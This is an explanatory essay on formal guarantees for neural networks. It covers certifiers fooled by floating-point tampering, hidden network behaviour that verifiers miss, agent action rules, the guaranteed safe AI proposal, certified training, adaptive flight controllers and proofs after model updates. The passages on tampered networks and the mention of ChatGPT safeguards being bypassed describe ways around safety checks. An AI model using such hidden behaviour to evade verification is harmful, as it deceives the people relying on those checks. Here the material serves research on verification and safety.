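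Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used a similar cancellation to make a certifier give false guarantees. A certifier is a program that guarantees that no small change to an image will alter its label. This one approves an image if the winning label's score leads every other score by more than the largest change its slope limit allows. Its code had been formally verified, and it calculated with exact fractions. On three normally trained networks, Murray found false guarantees only for changes of about two millionths or less. No ordinary test image had a false guarantee at the usual size of change.

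Murray then altered the weights so that large values cancelled each other inside the network. A digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still issued guarantees for 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those guarantees were false. For a network that classifies photographs of objects, at least 370 guarantees were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

The order of the additions can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of images processed together. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built digit classifiers with hidden behaviour that depends on such details. On the same graphics processor and software, one classified 98.11% of images correctly when it received them ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it received them one at a time. Another failed only at a particular numerical precision, and none of the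 verifiers they tested reliably detected its hidden behaviour. The verifiers included β-CROWN, one of the methods used in the tool that won the 2026 verification competition.

In both studies someone had tampered with the network, so the threat is greatest for a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier. Murray's results suggest that rounding rarely matters in practice for ordinary networks, but a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish them from networks with altered weights.

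Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *A domain-theoretic framework for robustness analysis of neural networks*, round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This protects the verifier's own calculation from rounding errors, though they say that such fully validated methods do not yet scale to large networks. Szász and colleagues proved that this rounding method doesn't cover rounding in the network itself unless the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as the network. Engineers would therefore need hardware that always calculates in a known order. Alternatively, they could use fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit.

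Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the input region, and requires the winning score to lead by that much more. In 32-bit arithmetic, this reduced the share of digit images that were both correctly classified and certified from 95.4% to 95.2%. For photographs of objects, the share fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, but measuring the finished network's rounding errors raised it to 27.5%. The method lost nothing in 64-bit arithmetic and could not certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic.

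### Limits on text

A language model scores every possible next token. Before picking one, a program can rule out all the tokens that would break a required format. This can guarantee, for example, that a reply is "yes" or "no", whatever the model's weights are. A program can also block any action by an AI agent that is not on an approved list.

Such guarantees have the same gaps as a numerical range. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, "yes" and "no" are both in the right format, but the wrong answer could kill someone. An agent that may read files and send emails can email a confidential file to a stranger using only permitted actions, just as the car crashed using only permitted accelerations. A rule about sequences of actions can prevent this by blocking emails to outsiders once the agent has opened a confidential file. A program can enforce that rule exactly,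 provided somebody has labelled the confidential files correctly.

A rule against harmful text in general is much harder to write. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts, so the rule would need a very detailed model of the world. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

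### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless argue that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees. Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it does not.

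In the car-following example, the world model is the equations of motion, the safety specification is the absence of collisions, and the verifier is the theorem prover together with the network verifier. Each part can be more or less rigorous. For example, a world model might be a learned simulator that nobody can interpret, a model that experts have fully checked, or one derived from the laws of physics.

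The argument for the proposal starts from the weakness of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. (That supports better theory in general more than it supports formal proof.)

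The best feature of the proposal is that nobody has to verify the AI itself. Steve Omohundro, one of its authors, describes a gatekeeper that stands between the AI and the world. The AI must supply a proof that each plan meets the specification, and the gatekeeper blocks any plan whose proof fails. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so the size of the network no longer matters. For machines that make DNA, Omohundro suggests a list of sequences approved by a safety board, so the gatekeeper doesn't have to judge which sequences are dangerous.

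### Critics and replies

One criticism is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

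Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because people may not be able to check the AI's model. They acknowledge a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability where human behaviour is involved.

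Another critic, Andrew Dickson, thought most advocates were promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes the proposal, because a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm.

In early 2025, Nora Ammann, another of the proposal's authors, answered a range of objections in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. Ammann argues that a model can be useful without being precise. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Engineers can also monitor the real system and switch to a cautious backup if it departs from the model.

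In the discussion below Ammann's article, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, called it "vaporware". Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but current and near-future AI to argue that they are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds also liked the idea of monitoring but thought it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection is weak, because the guarantee holds only while the model fits the world, and engineers would use monitoring to detect when it stops fitting. The complaint about scope is stronger. Another commenter asked how anyone could write a cautious model of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it.

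Ammann largely concedes the point about language, saying that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Ammann recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and secure software, and argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses. The two sides therefore disagree less about text than about how much valuable work is in domains that people can model.

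Since then, AI has made it much easier to prove statements, and the verifier has become the easiest of the three parts to imagine. Ammann cited a rise from 26% to 63% in one year on a test of machine-checked mathematics. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work out both the theory and the machine-checked proofs for the rounding method. But people still have to decide whether the statement being proved is the right one, and Murray had to check that the definitions and main theorems meant what they were supposed to mean. The certifier that runs on real networks is also a separate program that has not been proved correct.

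### A demonstration both sides could accept

Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration project. A persuasive one would control something that people already run by conventional methods, such as part of an electricity grid. The engineers would publish the world model and the specification in advance. Independent teams would then look for harmful events that the specification allows, and for measurements that the world model rules out. They should also record how much useful work the gatekeeper blocks, because a gatekeeper can achieve perfect safety by blocking everything.

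Such a project could measure ε. By the rule of three, it would need three million steps without a mismatch between the model and the grid to support a figure of one in a million. That evidence applies only to similar steps, and a powerful AI searching for the best plan might settle on the rare ones where the model is wrong. The test should therefore include an AI rewarded for finding such steps.

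Success with a grid would not answer the question about psychology. To answer that, researchers could write a formal specification for detecting harmful advice, then pay people and use AI systems to look for replies that pass it but that a panel judges harmful. If each revision of the specification made such replies much rarer without blocking most useful advice, even Ammann's view of chatbots would look too pessimistic. If such replies stayed easy to find, developers would have to rely on other methods for text.

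## What guaranteed limits cost in accuracy and adaptability

Most guaranteed limits restrict a model less than a gatekeeper that blocks everything, but they still have drawbacks. A limit may exclude the right output. Training a network so that a verifier can prove its bounds may make the network less accurate. A model that keeps learning soon has different weights from those the proof covers.

### When the right output is outside the limit

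If the right output is outside the allowed set, the error is at least the distance from that output to the nearest allowed one. Suppose a limit stops a network from moving an aircraft's control surface more than 5 degrees, but the aircraft is damaged and needs 8. The error is then at least 3 degrees, whatever the network has learned. If the turning force is proportional to the angle, the aircraft gets at most 62.5% of the force it needs.

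The error a limit causes in rare cases hardly changes the average error, as with the loss of a rare peak to weight decay. If one flight in 10,000 needs 8 degrees and the limit stops the output 3 degrees short, the average squared error rises by only 9/10,000, but the aircraft may crash.

Raising the limit to 8 degrees removes the squared error of 9 when the aircraft is damaged, but it lets a faulty network do more harm. If a fault drives the surface to its limit when the right angle is 0, the higher limit raises the squared error from 25 to 64. It therefore lowers the average squared error only if damage is more than (64 − 25)/9, or about 4.3, times as common as these faults. Engineers could raise the limit only when a sensor detects damage, but it would stay at 5 degrees whenever the sensor missed the damage.

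If a limit excludes some of the right outputs, no training method can reduce the error this forces, because that error depends only on the limit and the right outputs. A projection layer need not, in principle, reduce accuracy when the right outputs all obey the limit, since networks with such a layer can still approximate every function that obeys it.

### Training for provable bounds

Interval propagation often gives limits too loose to prove anything about an ordinary image classifier, even when small changes to the image would not change its answer. Suppose a classifier scores a picture 6 for "cat", the right label, and 3 for "dog". For all small changes to the pixels, interval propagation puts the cat score between 2 and 9 and the dog score between 1 and 6. These limits don't prove that "cat" always scores higher, because the lower limit for "cat", 2, is below the upper limit for "dog",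 6.

Certified training builds these limits into the penalty it minimises. In the simplest version, the program replaces the ordinary scores, 6 and 3, with the worst-case ones, 2 and 6. Softmax turns the ordinary scores into 95% confidence in the right label and the worst-case scores into 2%. The usual penalty, minus the logarithm of that confidence, rises from 0.05 to 4.0, so training adjusts the weights to narrow the intervals. Narrower intervals make proofs easier, but training for them also discourages large weights that the network may need to distinguish similar classes.

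Newer methods combine this penalty with a less restrictive one. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes one such method, AD-CERT, which first trains a teacher network on adversarial examples. The network to be certified, the student, then receives an altered picture and has to match the probabilities that the teacher gives for the unaltered one. Training on an ordinary label always rewards more confidence, but the teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target. If the teacher gives 90% to "cat" and 5% to "dog", the student's cat score should exceed its dog score by ln(90/5), or 2.9.

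Researchers report two main figures for a certified network. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly with a proof that no change up to a given size alters the label. The table also gives the share that it still labels correctly under a strong automated attack. The size of a change is a fraction of the range from black to white, and the limit applies to every pixel. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet contain small photographs.

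| Images and largest change | Teacher, standard | AD-CERT, standard | AD-CERT, unbroken by attack | AD-CERT, certified | Intervals only, standard | Intervals only, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 67.5% | 56.0% |
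| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 74–79% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% | 26.8% | 19.8% |

The last two columns are history. They come from a later re-run of training on interval limits alone, a method from the late 2010s. (The teacher's accuracy at 8/255 is a range because Melis and colleagues give two different figures for it.)

Provable bounds now reduce accuracy hardly at all on digits, but by a lot on photographs. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, the student's accuracy on unaltered images is 9.5 percentage points lower than the teacher's. However, the bounds are proven to hold for the student on 65% of the images, while the verifier could not prove them for the teacher on any of the first ten images it tried, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

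Most of the loss comes from what the network learns, so better verifiers would recover little of it. At 2/255, the attack breaks 10.8 points of the student's correct answers, and no verifier could prove those robust. Only 3.3 points are neither broken nor proved, so a perfect verifier could add at most 3.3 points to certified accuracy. At 8/255, it could add less than one point.

Some of the accuracy lost in earlier work was clearly due to the training method. AD-CERT beats interval training on both standard and certified accuracy in every row of the table. When Melis and colleagues lowered the weight on the interval penalty for TinyImageNet from a high value, both accuracies improved at first, so the strongest penalty had made the network less accurate without making it easier to certify. Below a certain weight, certified accuracy fell sharply while standard accuracy kept rising.

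Recent gains are small. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that its method, CC-DIST, beat earlier results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by 1.76 points in standard accuracy and 0.92 in certified accuracy, and describes such gains as in line with the best in the field. At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen by only half a point since interval training. But SortNet, a network built from a different kind of unit with a limited slope, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255, with slightly higher standard accuracy than AD-CERT. It does much worse than AD-CERT on the other photographs, so its design works well in that setting but not in general.

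These losses come from guaranteeing one demanding property, that no small change to a picture alters its label. Guaranteeing other properties can bring much smaller losses. In *SMLE*, Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025) trained networks to obey rules of the form "if the input is in this region, the output must be in that one". Their design clips the values in a late layer between limits set by two simple models, so the proof needs to cover only the simple parts, however large the rest of the network is. For example, if a clipped value lies between 0 and 2 and the output multiplies it by 3, the output can reach 6. If the rule allows only 5, the program reduces the multiplier to 2.5. Francobaldi and Lombardi report slightly lower accuracy than with methods that correct the training data and the outputs. The guarantee holds only if the last correction of the weights succeeds.

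### The X-15 crash

All these networks stop learning before anyone uses them. Aircraft engineers have also tried controllers that adjust their own parameters in flight, because damage or a change of speed can make the original settings wrong. The X-15, an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968, was one of the first aircraft with such a controller.

Only the third X-15 had the adaptive controller, the MH-96. It adjusted its own gains, the numbers that set how strongly the control surfaces respond to an error, but it was not a neural network. It raised each gain until it detected the start of an oscillation, then lowered that gain. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the other two, especially during re-entry.

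On 15 November 1967 the third X-15 broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence:

1. A minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system.
2. The aircraft drifted to the right, and Adams, who had switched an instrument to a rarely used mode, did not correct the drift.
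3. Almost four minutes after launch, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it half a minute later, in an upside-down dive.
4. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to oscillate, and drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at 26 degrees a second.
5. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the forces from these oscillations. They also blame the untested experiment, and ground controllers who kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum, so it had a gain limit, but nobody had proved that the aircraft would be stable everywhere below that limit. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only one to have killed the crew of a vehicle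 with adaptive flight control.

In 2008, Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effect in one control surface. The simulated aircraft went into a dive and never recovered with a model of the MH-96, but it completed the flight with a modern adaptive controller. They conclude that modern controllers would have made every X-15 flight safe, but one simulated failure is far too little evidence for that. They assumed the size of the fault, and the new controller also measured more of the aircraft's motion and started from a better fixed design, so the improvement may not be due entirely to its proved adaptation rule.

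### A neural network in the F-15

In the 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks in its control loop. The test simulated a failure in which the left stabilator, one of two movable tail surfaces that control pitch and roll, froze in place. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe the flights in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*.

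Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to the commands of a conventional controller. Every 0.0125 seconds, they adjusted their weights to reduce the gap between the aircraft's motion and the motion the pilot should have felt. The engineers restrained them in three ways:

- Each weight had a maximum size.
- The networks ignored errors inside a "dead zone", which was 20% wider than the errors seen in fairly aggressive simulated manoeuvres.
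- A separate flight computer applied limits and safety monitors. Slides by Bosworth report that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive inputs from the pilot.

Two pilots flew in formation and rated how easily they could hold their position, on a scale where lower is better and anything below 4 is good:

| Left stabilator | Pilot A, no network | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, no network | Pilot B, network on |
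|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Frozen at its normal angle | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The networks brought no consistent improvement. Pilot A said the aircraft felt more responsive in one test, consistent with data showing that the network had cut unwanted roll by about 30% near the aircraft's natural frequency. Pilot B's two ratings of 7 were due to roll oscillations that the pilot's own corrections kept going. The pilots had also adapted. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 between the first and second attempts without help from the network, which left less for it to improve.

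Bosworth and Williams-Hayes then put the weights from one of Pilot B's bad flights into a mathematical model of the aircraft. A single weight learned by the pitch network caused most of the odd roll response. Moving one of the roll network's weights from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 restored a normal response, but the roll network had not learned this value because every roll error fell inside the dead zone. Another weight, in the pitch network, had reached its limit, and a higher limit might have improved the aircraft's pitch response.

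The F-15's safeguards therefore reduced its networks' ability to adapt and still allowed a harmful correction. They limited how much the networks could change, but nobody had proved that every permitted change was safe. A smaller dead zone might have let the roll network correct the oscillation, but it might also have made the network react to every small error. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes a later, improved network and notes that the earlier one gave little or no improvement when control surfaces failed.

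### Adaptive laws with proved limits

A controller can keep learning and still have a guarantee if the proof covers the learning rule instead of one set of weights. Suppose a controller has one parameter θ, whose right value r is unknown but constant. Let e be the error in the aircraft's motion and x a measured signal, and suppose they change over time t as follows:

de/dt = −e + (θ − r)x

dθ/dt = −ex

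The first line describes the physics, and the second is the learning rule, which never uses r. The quantity V = e² + (θ − r)² changes at the rate 2e(−e + (θ − r)x) − 2(θ − r)ex. The terms with x cancel, leaving −2e², so V can never grow. If e starts at 0 and θ starts 3 away from its right value, r, neither the error nor the distance from θ to r can exceed 3. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function.

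The proof assumes that the first equation is right. Real aircraft have delays, noise and control surfaces with limited travel, any of which can make θ drift. Dydek and colleagues therefore add a term that pulls the parameters back once their overall size passes a chosen value θ_max. For a single positive parameter, the pull is θ(1 − θ/θ_max)². It is zero at θ_max and strengthens as θ grows, so θ can still exceed θ_max. If θ_max is 5 and persistent errors push θ up by 2 a second, θ settles at about 7.6. An engineer who needs θ to stay below 5 must choose a smaller θ_max or a hard limit.

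NASA sets a hard limit on how much adaptive control can change the steering commands of the Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions. A conventional controller calculates each command, and the adaptive part multiplies it by a gain that is normally 1. The gain rises when the rocket responds too slowly, falls when the commands begin to oscillate, and otherwise drifts back to 1. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) gives the gain's range as 0.5 to 2. Rocket engineers normally require a controller to stay stable if its gain halves or doubles, so this range roughly matches the margin that the conventional design already has.

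That margin was meant to cover errors in the engineers' model of the rocket, and the adaptive gain can use it up. A system that is stable at every fixed gain from 0.5 to 2 can also become unstable if the gain keeps changing within that range, so the engineers analysed changing gains separately. After modifying the design, they found a Lyapunov proof of stability for the parts that raise the gain and return it to 1. They had no such proof for the part that lowers the gain, and relied on approximate analysis and simulation.

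The rocket first flew on 16 November 2022. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) reports that the gain generally stayed within 10% of 1, apart from a larger change in one axis as the boosters burned out, which simulations had predicted. The flight is good evidence that the adaptive part does no harm in normal conditions, but weak evidence that it would help in an emergency, because none occurred. The evidence that it would help comes from simulations, where it nearly doubled the margin of stability, and from tests on a fighter jet that imitated the rocket's motion.

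The limit also excludes gains that some faults would require. If a fault cut the effect of every command by 80%, as Dydek and colleagues assumed for one surface of the X-15, full compensation would need a gain of 5. With a limit of 2, the rocket would get only 40% of the intended effect.

### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face the same problem when a company wants to improve an approved model. EASA's guidance avoids it by covering only frozen models. In the United States, Congress in 2022 allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a medical device together with a plan for changing it later. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

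The document, called a predetermined change control plan, describes the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new review.

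A company might plan to retrain its tumour-detection software whenever hospitals buy a new type of scanner. The plan could require a test on 500 held-out scans, each containing a tumour, to show with 95% confidence that each new version finds at least 90% of tumours. Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 5.5 percentage points, so a version must find at least 95.5% of the tumours in the test to pass. Using the same 500 scans for ten versions would raise the margin to about 7.3 points and the pass mark to 97.3%. Testing each version on fresh scans would keep its pass mark at 95.5%.

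This approach keeps more adaptability than freezing the model, but its guarantee is statistical and depends on the scans being representative. It also delays urgent improvements that nobody foresaw, because they have to wait for a review.

### Proving a model again after an update

Even a small update can invalidate a proof. A verifier can prove that the output of Armstrong's network never rises above 0.002 for x between 0 and 1 by splitting the region at 1/2. If an update changes the 40 in both exponents to 42, the same split still proves the limit, so the verifier needs only two quick passes. But if the update raises the two output weights from 40 to 41, the output at x = 0 becomes about 1 and the limit no longer holds.

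Compression is a common kind of update, in which developers round a network's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) reports that a certified CIFAR-10 network rounded to 8 bits had a standard accuracy of 68.3% but a certified accuracy of only 17.9%. A network trained with the compression in mind had 71.2% standard and 58.3% certified accuracy. Developers who know what kind of update is coming can therefore train for it and keep most of the proofs, but a test of standard accuracy may not reveal that a network trained without this preparation has lost them.

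Several tools save time by reusing parts of an old proof. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes earlier tools that start from the case splits or intermediate bounds that worked for a similar network. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of the original network's proof to verify a compressed version. Each time the original proof rules out a combination of units being on or off, MUC-G4 records a minimal set of conflicting conditions. It then uses these sets to guide the search on the compressed network.

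Another method stores a template, which is a box of values at one layer for which a verifier has already proved the property. If the values for a new question fall inside the box, the proof is complete and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the time this saves:

speed-up = 1/(1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L)

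Here L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the template, ρ is the share of questions that fall inside the template, and c is the time spent making and checking templates, as a fraction of the normal verification time. With L = 7, k = 2 and c = 0.1, the verifier runs 1.9 times as fast as it would without templates if 80% of questions fall inside, and slightly slower if only 10% do.

Das and colleagues found that the share varies widely between networks. A template that covers many questions must allow for every unit left undecided in any of them, which can make the box too loose for a proof. Their tool, which selects where to put templates and when to do without them, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the previous template method. They tested it on many questions about one network, but not on updates to a network. However, a template depends only on the layers after it, so it stays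 valid when an update changes only earlier layers. If an update changes only the last layers, the verifier can reuse its bounds for the earlier ones.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) avoid needing a new proof after each update by computing a region of weights in which every model meets the requirement. Developers can then train on any data by any method. If the new weights fall outside the region, developers can move them to the nearest point in it.

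Suppose the model is y = ax + b with a = 2 and b = 1, and the output must not exceed 4 for x between 0 and 1. Every model with a between 1.5 and 2.5 and b between 0.5 and 1.5 is safe, because the highest possible output is 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. An update to a = 3 and b = 0.8 is outside this box of allowed values, so the method reduces a to 2.5, even though the update was safe, with a highest output of 3.8. The box leaves out some safe models because the full safe region, where b and a + b are both at most 4, is not a box.

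In tests of the method, the requirement was usually to stay accurate on an earlier task while learning a new one, such as in image recognition or hate speech detection. The method did at least as well as ordinary ways of preventing forgetting, and added the guarantee. Accuracy on the earlier task is estimated from a sample, so the guarantee has a small probability of failing and depends on the sample being representative. Each further task adds a requirement, which can only shrink the region within which the model can learn, so it may eventually be unable to learn new tasks.

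### Is the trade-off inherent?

Any fixed limit can exclude the right output, and engineers can't know how serious this problem is until they measure how often it happens. They can record every command that a limit changes, then use a tested model of the aircraft to calculate what the original command would have done. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes did something similar when they moved one weight to its limit. Repeating this comparison over many flights and faults would show how often limits prevent harm and how often they cause it.

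For images, the trade-off may not be inherent. People usually can't see a change of 2/255, so they give both versions of a picture the same label. A classifier that matched their labels would be both accurate and stable. It is less clear whether training can find such a classifier, and whether a verifier could prove its stability.

At a perturbation size of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT has a standard accuracy of 79.2% and a certified accuracy of 65.1%, while CC-DIST has 81.6% and 64.6%, so these single results don't show which method is better. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) argues for comparing each method's Pareto front, which is the set of results that no other setting of the method beats on both measures. Researchers should plot these fronts for larger networks and more training data, next to the share of images that resist attack in networks trained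 without proofs. If certified accuracy and resistance to attack kept rising together, the present gap between them would be due to current training methods. If resistance to attack kept improving while certified accuracy stalled, the need for a proof would itself be limiting accuracy.

Researchers could update a model on a new task in three ways: with no restriction, within a certified region of weights, or with any weights as long as a verifier proves again at the end that the model meets the requirement. If the re-verified model matched the unrestricted one but the model kept within the region did worse, the region would be too small and a better method could enlarge it. If the re-verified model also did worse, the requirement might conflict with the new task. On a small enough network, an exact search of the weights could show whether any model that meets the requirement does better.
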